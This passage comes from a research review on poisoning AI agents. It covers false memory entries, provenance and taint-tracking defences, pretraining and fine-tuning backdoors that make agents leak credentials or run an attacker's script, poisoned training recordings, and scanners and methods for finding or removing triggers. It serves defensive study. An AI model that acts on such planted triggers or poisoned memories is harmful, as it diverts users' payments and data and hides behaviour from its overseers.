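In the main tests, PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action and allowed every confirmed one. Two partial versions failed to stop the attacks. One asked the models to mention sources in the text but did not check the separate fields, and attacks still succeeded 96.7% of the time in one test and 100% in another. The other searched for signs of an outside source after an ordinary summary had been written, and did no better than no defence.

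The guarantee depends on the labels. When Xu and colleagues deleted the source from 20% of entries, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The check added about 0.15 milliseconds per case in a small trial.

### When one bad source taints the rest

PPMF gives each claim the lowest trust of any of its sources. A simpler system gives a whole merged entry the lowest trust of any of its parts. This is a crude form of taint tracking, which labels everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted. It prevents laundering, since merging the letter with the user's words can't make the letter's claims more trusted. But if the assistant merges the user's statement about account A with the letter about account B, the user's statement also becomes untrusted, so a forger who fails to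 get the claim about B accepted can still make the assistant doubt the statement about A.

In the last row of the table, such a rule cut legitimate actions to 5.1%, against 53.9% with correct labels, and almost all of the remaining successes came from one model that often ignored the labels. In the complete system, the rule reduced task success to zero. But this was an extreme version of the rule, which gave each memory the lowest trust level found anywhere in its conversation. Every conversation contained a tool result, so every test memory got the lowest label.

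Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested a milder version in which the software merged only entries on the same topic. Each merged entry took the lowest trust level and earliest expiry date of its parts. Six models handled 60 simulated sessions of office work, and three refused to act on untrusted entries and asked the user instead. The user's answer was trusted at first, but the next merge made it untrusted, so these models asked again. With no attacker present, 189 of their 414 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already given.

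Cerruti et al. found a similar drawback when they kept a permission only if every source it cited had the authority to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who lacked that authority.

### Keeping claims and sources together

One remedy is never to merge entries with different levels of trust. The memory would then keep A from the user and B from the letter as separate entries, so the conflict would remain visible. Motwani tested this as part of a stricter system. With that system, the three cautious models completed 86% of requests without involving the user, compared with 70–75% when merging across trust levels was allowed. The stricter system also changed other rules, such as always preferring the user's value, so keeping entries separate may not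 explain the whole gain.

Motwani did not measure the extra storage. Jayaram and colleagues reduced 290 entries to 191 by combining only equivalent lessons, which gives some idea of what merging saves. A ban on merging across trust levels would give up part of that saving and leave more near-duplicates taking up the limited number of places in each search's results.

Another option is to keep the original text beside the summary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, linked each summary to the pages of conversation it came from and trained a small model to decide when to consult them. On a test of recall over long conversations, summaries alone gave 75.5% accuracy, the original text alone 87.3%, and the combination 85.1%. The combination used 54.1% fewer input tokens than reading the originals every time, not counting the tokens used by the small model, and took 6.8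 seconds per question instead of 17.2. This method requires storing the entire history as well as the summaries.

Zhu and colleagues did not test attacks. Their small model identified 71.7% of the questions that needed the original text, but an entry stripped of its source might be especially easy to miss, because "The supplier's account is B" looks like a complete answer. In Kwon's test, Zep also kept the original remarks but still created the flat facts beside them.

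A system that keeps the originals can instead rebuild its memory from them periodically. Cerruti and colleagues did this after every three batches of messages. Unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% with no loss of legitimate ones, although the model writing the memory had to read 1.2 to 3.0 times as much text. The benefit didn't always last. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

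The most precise remedy attributes each part of a summary to its own source, as PPMF does and as the labels used by Zhan and colleagues do. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) also limits what each source can establish. A sentence in an outside document can describe something but can't grant a permission, whatever it claims about its author. The agent can therefore still use the letter as information, but not as authorisation for a payment. This remedy requires an extra labelling step, which is sometimes wrong. In Zhan and colleagues' complete system, 0.6% of labels were too generous and 0.7% too strict.

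Even for a single claim, taking the minimum can make agreement between sources count against the claim. If the user gives the account as A and a supplier's email later agrees, the email becomes another source for A and, under PPMF's formula, lowers trust in A unless the software has recorded a confirmation from the user.

A correct link to a source also doesn't guarantee a correct summary. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method for summarising several documents that keeps a pointer from each summary sentence to the passages behind it. The paper warns that merging two slightly different claims can leave a pointer to a passage that doesn't quite support the sentence. Cerruti and colleagues found the same problem in their filtered memories, where 5.4% of unauthorised requests still appeared permitted. The records cited people who could grant permission, but misstated what those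 people had allowed or didn't show that they had withdrawn permission.

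## How poisoned training data becomes behaviour

Poisoned training data is harder to inspect than a false memory, which is stored as text that someone can find and read. Training on poisoned text changes the model's weights, but no single weight means "pay the attacker when this phrase appears". Developers also usually release the weights without the training data, so outsiders can't search that data for the poisoned text.

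### How repeated text changes the weights

Pretraining adjusts the weights by a simple rule. The training algorithm computes a loss L, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the piece of text, or token, that actually came next. It then changes the weights θ to reduce the loss:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. This rule does not depend on whether the text is true or who wrote it. If many documents put a certain action after a certain phrase, training on each one moves the weights a little towards producing that action after that phrase.

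A single document usually has only a small effect. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment that inserted new facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. The probability rose each time a fact appeared and partly fell back as training continued on other text, but the gains from repeated appearances accumulated. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training data and the model's chance of recalling it correctly. Both results concern ordinary factual statements, but the same update rule applies to planted ones.

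### Why a rare trigger leaves ordinary behaviour alone

A model can keep its response to a rare trigger despite training on a large amount of ordinary text, even if it needs repetition to learn a fact. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change that response.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove an exact version of this for a very simple kind of model. A linear model scores an input x by computing f·x, where f is its list of weights. Suppose there is a direction u, of length 1, in which the clean data has no component, so that u·x = 0 for every clean input. Suppose also that the poison lies entirely along u. The clean examples then have no effect on the part of f that points along u, and the poison has no effect on the rest. Training ends with

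f_poisoned = f_clean + c·u

where c is the strength of the planted association. On a clean input the extra term vanishes, because u·x = 0, and the poisoned model gives exactly the same score as the clean one. If the attacker adds an amount α of the trigger to the input, the score rises by αc, which can be enough to change the model's decision.

A language model is far from linear, and a phrase on an invoice shares words with much ordinary text, so the separation can only be approximate. Still, the proof shows why testing the assistant on ordinary invoices may reveal nothing. Those tests measure f_clean·x, the part of its behaviour that the attacker did not change.

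### What later clean training removes

Developers rarely deploy a model straight after pretraining, and many start from a model that someone else has trained. Whether their own clean training removes a backdoor depends on whether its updates happen to push against it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

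L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η G_b·G_c

Here L_b is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted action. G_b is the gradient of that loss, and G_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A training step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the product of G_b and G_c is negative, strengthens it if the product is positive, and leaves it roughly unchanged if the product is near zero.

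Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested this with coding agents. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Before any clean training, the agents did this in all 100 test cases containing the trigger. Clean fine-tuning cut the rate to 8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Among versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the backdoor that was weakest initially to 95% for the strongest.

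The best-known earlier result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to a summary by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, it found that backdoors for writing vulnerable code stayed active through reinforcement learning meant to make the model safe. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues later studied agents in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), giving heavily poisoned ones further training on thousands of clean examples. When the trigger was present, the agents still leaked private information in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in every web-browsing task. These backdoors may simply have been stronger to begin with, since a quarter to a half of the data used to create them was poisoned.

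Boisvert and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved a poisoned agent's work but barely affected its backdoor. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate on customer-service tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the share of tasks in which the trigger caused a leak fell from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the training tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent never lost reward for leaking data.

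### A number of documents instead of a percentage

Much of the earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models normally train on more text, so under this assumption they are harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data.

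The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This attack is crude, but researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. The team compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack did not succeed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

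The poisoned share of a training set is

share = nℓ / D

where n is the number of poisoned documents, ℓ their average length and D the total number of tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table sets this against the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need in order to control 0.1% of the data. Each row assumes about 20 training tokens per parameter, the standard ratio in the experiment.

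| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The training set grows almost 22-fold from the first row to the last. In the experiment, the number of poisoned documents the attacker needed did not grow, whereas under the old assumption it would have grown by the same factor. A larger training set also draws on more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to leave the same 250 documents.

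Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, and they did not establish whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent's actions, would require more poisoned data.

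### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, in three further stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

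The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The command is fixed, but the attacker can change the script at any time, so a single planted behaviour gives the attacker lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear naturally on computers at Anthropic. The user's own request can supply this second kind of trigger and set off the backdoor, so the attacker needs no access to the machine. For the firm's assistant, the equivalent would be a trigger phrase that real suppliers already print on their invoices.

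They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as in a technical manual. Others demonstrated it with a conversation in which the trigger appears and an assistant responds with the command. The table gives attack success rates after all the training stages, averaged over three training runs with 0.1% poison. "In 32 attempts" means the share of prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, and "per attempt" means the share of all individual tries that produced it.

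| Trigger, type of poison and measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, rule stated, in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, rule stated, per attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, rule stated, in 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, rule stated, per attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| File path, rule demonstrated, in 32 attempts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
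| Rare string, rule demonstrated, in 32 attempts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so it is relevant to an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success. A single request to the 4B agent has about an even chance of triggering the command. The backdoor must work much better on some requests than on others, because about 7% of prompts never produced the command. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, almost every prompt would have produced it at least once.

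Results also varied between training runs. With the file-path trigger and stated rules, the 32-attempt rate ranged from 87.9% to 96.7% for the 4B model, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7B model, and from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest. The average clearly rises with size, but three runs per size, with no model above 4 billion parameters, are weak evidence about much larger models.

Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. Right after pretraining, the 4B model produced the command on 30.2% of file-path prompts in 32 attempts. After fine-tuning, the rate was 92.0%, and the two later stages barely changed it. The researchers' explanation is that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and that fine-tuning taught it to answer requests with a command, which the planted rule then supplied.

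The agents gave little sign of the backdoor in normal use. Poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of clean command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The file-path trigger worked about equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned data, which suggests that the models had learned a general pattern rather than memorizing examples.

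To test how little poison an attack needs, Hu and colleagues trained 4B models with less of it, using stated rules and the rare-string trigger. When poison made up 0.0005% of the data (2,500 documents), the finished agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. With 20 times as much poison, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to noise, since each figure comes from a single training run. The results are evidence that a trace of the backdoor can survive even at the smaller amount, but they don't reliably show how strong it is.

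If 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of the data, the main experiments at 0.1% used about 500,000 documents, far more than Souly and colleagues' 250. But documents differ in length, and the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. A similar amount of text thus reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment and very rarely produced a specific command in Hu and colleagues', where the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive three more stages of training. Hu and colleagues also gave every model size the same amount of data, so their experiment cannot show whether an agent backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage.

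### Stated rules and demonstrated behaviour

Stating the rule was far more effective than demonstrating it (92.7% against 3.2% for the 4B model), which is surprising because the demonstrations look much more like what the agent later does. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response pattern, which clean conversations can later overwrite with better responses to similar requests. They suggest that a stated rule teaches something more like a belief about what the situation calls for. Clean training improves how the agent acts but doesn't contradict that belief, so the agent still acts on it, even in a format that appeared nowhere in the poison.

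Other work shows that models can adopt behaviour they have only read about. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the finding to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a model on text that described a fictional chatbot called Pangolin as speaking German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, report preliminary results in which documents that merely discussed a model's tendency to cheat on its scoring could increase or decrease its cheating. The effect also has benign uses. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended principles, which changed the values the models learned from identical later training.

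Whether a trained-in claim counts as a "belief" depends on what one tests. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes three criteria: the claim should affect the model's answers on related subjects, withstand challenge, and resemble true statements in the model's internal activity. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on documents that all assumed some false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature in tasks like writing software for an oven. It held on to many such claims through a four-turn debate with another model, and even when told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile.

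Hu and colleagues' backdoor meets part of the first criterion, since it carried over to new file paths and a new conversation format. They did not challenge the agent about the rule or examine its internal activity, and they present the belief account only as a possible explanation. Document variety may also confound the comparison between stated rules and demonstrations. The stated rules came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in 20, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety among documents was an important reason claims spread to related tasks. The gap is so large that variety alone seems unlikely to explain it, but the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of stating the rule.

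The same tests are relevant to memory poisoning, because Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false claims in the prompt. The model used these claims in its work about as readily as those it had been trained on, but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to hold on to prompted claims. The training helped, but the models still abandoned the claims when someone challenged them over several turns. A retrieved memory also reaches the model through its input, so a user who questions account B may be more likely to get the model to abandon a false memory than a false claim in its weights. This is an inference, because these experiments put the claims in the system prompt and not in an agent's memory.

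### How poison gets into training data

Anyone can publish a web page, but a page affects a model only if a developer collects it and keeps it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments posted on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid posting anything harmful on real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the software that prepares training data. The text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters. The overall probability is

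0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could manage. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiments would take more than 370 million attempts. The web-comment route therefore looks much more practical for simple backdoors than for the agent backdoor at full strength.

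The estimate depends on one set of filters, and it may be too high if websites block automated comments in ways the archived pages don't show. How the text gets onto a page also matters. Graf and colleagues found that text in automatically placed advertisements hardly ever reaches training data, because their content loads separately from the page the crawler saves.

They also tested whether such comments would change a model, using text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4. Larger models lost more of the effect, the opposite of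 what Hu and colleagues found. However, Hu and colleagues planted a specific action behind a trigger rather than a mild preference without one, and the models in the two studies overlap little in size, so neither trend is a safe guide to the largest models.

Fine-tuning data is a narrower route, because the attacker has to supply examples to a particular developer, perhaps as a contractor or through a public dataset. But the attacker needs far fewer examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, using answers that contained nothing harmful. Its effect levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. Boisvert and colleagues found a sharp threshold for a customer-service agent with about 4,000 clean examples. The trigger never caused a leak with 40 poisoned examples,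 but it caused one in about 1% of tasks with 80 and in 97% with 100.

A developer can also import a backdoor from another model. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs or corrections of a larger teacher. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher and waits for others to use it. The student can inherit the backdoor even though the attacker never handles the student's data or training settings.

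### When an agent's sessions become training data

Developers often record a capable agent, the teacher, at work and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. These recordings can be poisoned even if the teacher has no backdoor. Each one lists what the teacher observed and what it did in response. If a web page or tool result contained a prompt injection and the teacher obeyed it, the recording pairs the injected text with the harmful action, and the cheaper agent is trained to treat that action as the right response.

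Boisvert and colleagues tested this in 2025 with two kinds of agent. In the customer-service tasks, a tool that appeared to keep compliance records returned an instruction to send the user's personal details to an outside server. In the web-browsing tasks, the instruction was hidden in the pages. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the customer-service training data and 2.3% of the web-browsing data. The web recordings had passed two automatic checks: one model inferred the goal of each session, and another kept only the sessions that made sense for that goal.

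The researchers then showed the trained students the same injected text. The customer-service student obeyed it in 100% of tasks, up from 17% before training, and the web student in 91.65%, up from 41%. The trigger was still a prompt injection, but training on the recordings had made the students much more likely to obey it. The recordings also made the students better at their jobs, with task success rising from 22.6% to 43.8% in customer service and from 0.6% to 16.3% on the web, so a developer looking only at performance would have seen an improvement.

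This route turns a runtime attack into a training attack, even if the attacker does not know that the training data exists. Suppose the firm's assistant reads the forged letter and pays account B, and the bank accepts the transfer. The company that makes the assistant collects the session as an example of a completed payment and trains its next model on it. Given the thresholds above, one such session would probably have little effect. But if the forger has sent similar letters to many firms, the new model may learn to accept changes of account that arrive in this form. Deleting the false entry from the first assistant's memory would not then remove the behaviour, which would be in the weights of every assistant that runs on the new model.

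Influence could also run the other way, with a poisoned memory carrying the trigger for a backdoor that is already in the weights. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that backdoored models and memory entries can both lie dormant until a particular context appears. If an attacker gets the trigger phrase into an agent's memory, retrieval would supply that context again and again. The chance of success in a later session would be

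P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(backdoor fires | trigger in the input)

This combination is inferred from separate experiments on memory and on backdoors. How well it would work probably depends on the trigger. A summarising model might drop a meaningless string of symbols, but it would be more likely to keep an ordinary file path or invoice phrase, since models are often instructed to record exact values when writing memories.

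Such an entry, for example "This supplier's invoices carry the phrase 'revised remittance terms'", could be true and could even come from the user, so neither checking the claim nor tracking its source would give the assistant a reason to distrust it. A check on the payment might still catch the attack. Under the rule that Xu and colleagues tested, a payment needs an account number that the user has confirmed, and the user would not have confirmed a number produced by the backdoor.

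## Finding and removing poison in memory and in weights

When the supplier complains in August that nobody has paid it, the firm has to find out why. If the cause is a false entry in the assistant's memory, someone can find and delete it, but a backdoor in the model's weights has no such entry to delete. Memory therefore looks much easier to repair. Recent experiments mostly support this, although finding the right entry and deleting nothing else is harder than it sounds.

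### Entries that look harmless on their own

Many defences check each new entry before the agent stores it. *MemPoison*, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, tests such checks against attacks at three levels of difficulty. In a direct attack, one entry states the whole false claim, as in "The supplier's account is B". A split attack spreads the claim over several entries. The agent might note in May that the supplier has two accounts, in June that the newer one has lower fees, and a week later that the newer one is B. A dormant attack plants an entry that takes effect only in a particular situation. One example in the paper is an instruction to send a blind copy of the end-of-month financial report to an outside address. The instruction has no effect until someone asks for that report.

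The benchmark has 1,227 cases. The researchers ran them on ten models with three kinds of memory store, repeating each run five times. The table gives the share of later responses that matched the attacker's target.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judging each new entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
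| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The combined defence lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%. The consistency check removed about 89% of successful direct attacks, but only 56% of split attacks and 64% of dormant ones.

A check that runs before an entry is stored can look only at that entry and at what the memory already holds. The harm depends on which entries the assistant later retrieves together and what the user then asks, and nobody knows either yet. The note that the supplier has two accounts may be true, and a filter strict enough to reject it would also reject much of what the firm wants the assistant to remember.

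Split attacks work only if the search returns all the pieces. Averaged over the write-time defences, the pieces entered memory but the search did not return them together in 38.6% of cases. When it did, they corrupted the response 83.6% of the time. Losing one piece is enough to break the claim, which probably explains why favouring reliable sources at retrieval worked well against split attacks but did little against direct or dormant ones.

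### Tracing a wrong payment to its entries

After a wrong payment, an investigator can repeat the request with one retrieved entry missing and see whether the answer changes. *MemPoison* defines the influence of entry i as

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

where r is the response with every retrieved entry present, r₋ᵢ is the response without entry i, and d measures the difference between them. For a pair of entries, it defines

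Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ)

Suppose d is 1 if the assistant goes back to paying account A, and 0 if it still pays account B. If the mistake requires both entries, removing either one makes the assistant pay A again, and so does removing both. Then Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so a positive value suggests that the entries cause harm in combination.

If the assistant has copied the forged claim into a payment record, two entries name account B, and removing only one changes nothing. The same formula then gives Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who tested the entries one at a time would wrongly conclude that both were harmless.

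When the researchers withheld the planted entries from retrieval, 95.7% of the corrupted responses became clean in direct attacks, 88.9% in split attacks and 92.2% in dormant ones. Memory poisoning is thus largely reversible once someone knows what to remove. The researchers knew because they had planted the entries. An investigator who didn't know which of 15 retrieved entries were planted would have 15 single removals to try, then 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, running the model again for each.

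In dormant attacks, removing the planted entry had a much larger effect when the triggering situation was present than in an ordinary situation. The firm should therefore repeat the request involving the invoice that went wrong, because a general question about the supplier might not activate the entry.

### Repairs that remove good memories

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can clean up their own memories in *MemSecBench*. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Once the poison was in memory, they gave the agent a neutral repair request that did not identify the poison. They then compared the memory before and after the repair, and did not count an agent's claim to have deleted something.

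On average, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. In another 30.2%, they dealt with the poison but lost something useful. For the firm, that might mean account A disappears from the assistant's memory along with account B.

The software around the model made a large difference to repair. With GPT-5.5 as the model and A-MEM as the memory system, repairs succeeded fully in 93.3% of cases under OpenClaw and 24.0% under HERMES. A system that is easy to repair is not necessarily hard to attack. With OpenClaw and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing the built-in memory files with A-MEM raised the share of full repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%, but the end-to-end attack success rate fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and the model that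 judged the results agreed with human annotators about nine times in ten. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but the gaps in repair rates are far too large to come from single runs or judging errors.

A repair usually concerns one assistant's memory, but some memories are shared. A different paper also titled *MemPoison*, by Wang and colleagues, describes workplace assistants that keep one memory for a whole chat channel. One member's message can affect the answers everyone else receives, and deleting the resulting entry protects everyone at once.

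### Scanning weights for a trigger

Ordinary security tools are of little use against a backdoor because a backdoored model contains no malicious program for them to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts backdoors with malware hidden in a model file, which conventional scanners can look for.

A poisoned agent's visible answers may show no sign of the poisoning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned to send out login credentials whenever the date in its system prompt falls in 2026. The user gets the same reply whether or not the agent sends the credentials, so an investigator would have to look at its tool calls. Filtering the input doesn't help unless the defender already knows that the date is the trigger.

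Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that searches for unknown triggers. It needs the model's weights, but no examples of the backdoor at work. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, under 510 text-generation settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with their triggers.

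The scanner then collects strings that recur in this output and scores each candidate x, averaging over several ordinary prompts:

score(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A low score is suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. This is often very little for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately. H measures how unpredictable the response is, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular output. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to other prompts and checks whether any sharply changes the model's behavior.

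The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a fixed-output backdoor of the kind tested. If the scanner finds 87.8% of these and raises no false alarms, a clean result leaves a probability of

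(0.1 × 0.122) / (0.1 × 0.122 + 0.9) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. For a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, a clean result leaves the probability at 10%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers that developers had fine-tuned into models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their final check needs a way to measure the misbehaviour. They used text similarity for backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and a code analyser for those that produced insecure code, so a payment backdoor would need a new check that examined the agent's transfers.

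The backdoor from Hu and colleagues would be a hard test. They planted it during pretraining, any file path containing a certain word could trigger it, and the most effective poison was ordinary prose. A marker that opens a chat turn may not make the model reproduce that prose.

Many backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger, which helps the defender because the scanner can succeed without reconstructing the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

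### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger might also be a situation with no fixed wording, such as any message implying that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer such triggers from the harmful action by searching for changes to a model's internal activity that produce it. The method requires knowing the action in advance. It recovered the triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

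*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that found phrases close in meaning to a backdoor's hidden trigger. When the trigger was a code word for deployment, the top results included "you are now deployed". When the trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found requests to role-play an archaic character. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so they would help an inspector decide where to look but would not prove that a backdoor existed.

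Other researchers monitor the model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers, called probes, that recognised when test models were about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, they ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Some worked without any examples of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this type need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender seldom has. This objection matters most when a model is inspected before deployment. A probe running during deployment could raise an alarm when the attacker supplies the trigger, but it would then have to stop the payment in time.

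Detecting a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some internal features indicated the trigger's presence almost perfectly but did not control the switch. The researchers could suppress the switch by removing other features further along the path from the trigger to the output.

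### Training a backdoor out

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor whose trigger they know, then train the model to respond normally to that trigger. They hope the training will disable both backdoors.

The idea rests on a measurement of what a trigger t does inside the model:

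T(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

where h is the model's internal activity at a given layer. For backdoors with the same purpose, T pointed in similar directions even when the triggers looked nothing alike. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, where 1 means an identical direction.

The main experiments used backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the share of 99 triggered requests that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did not refuse.

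| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
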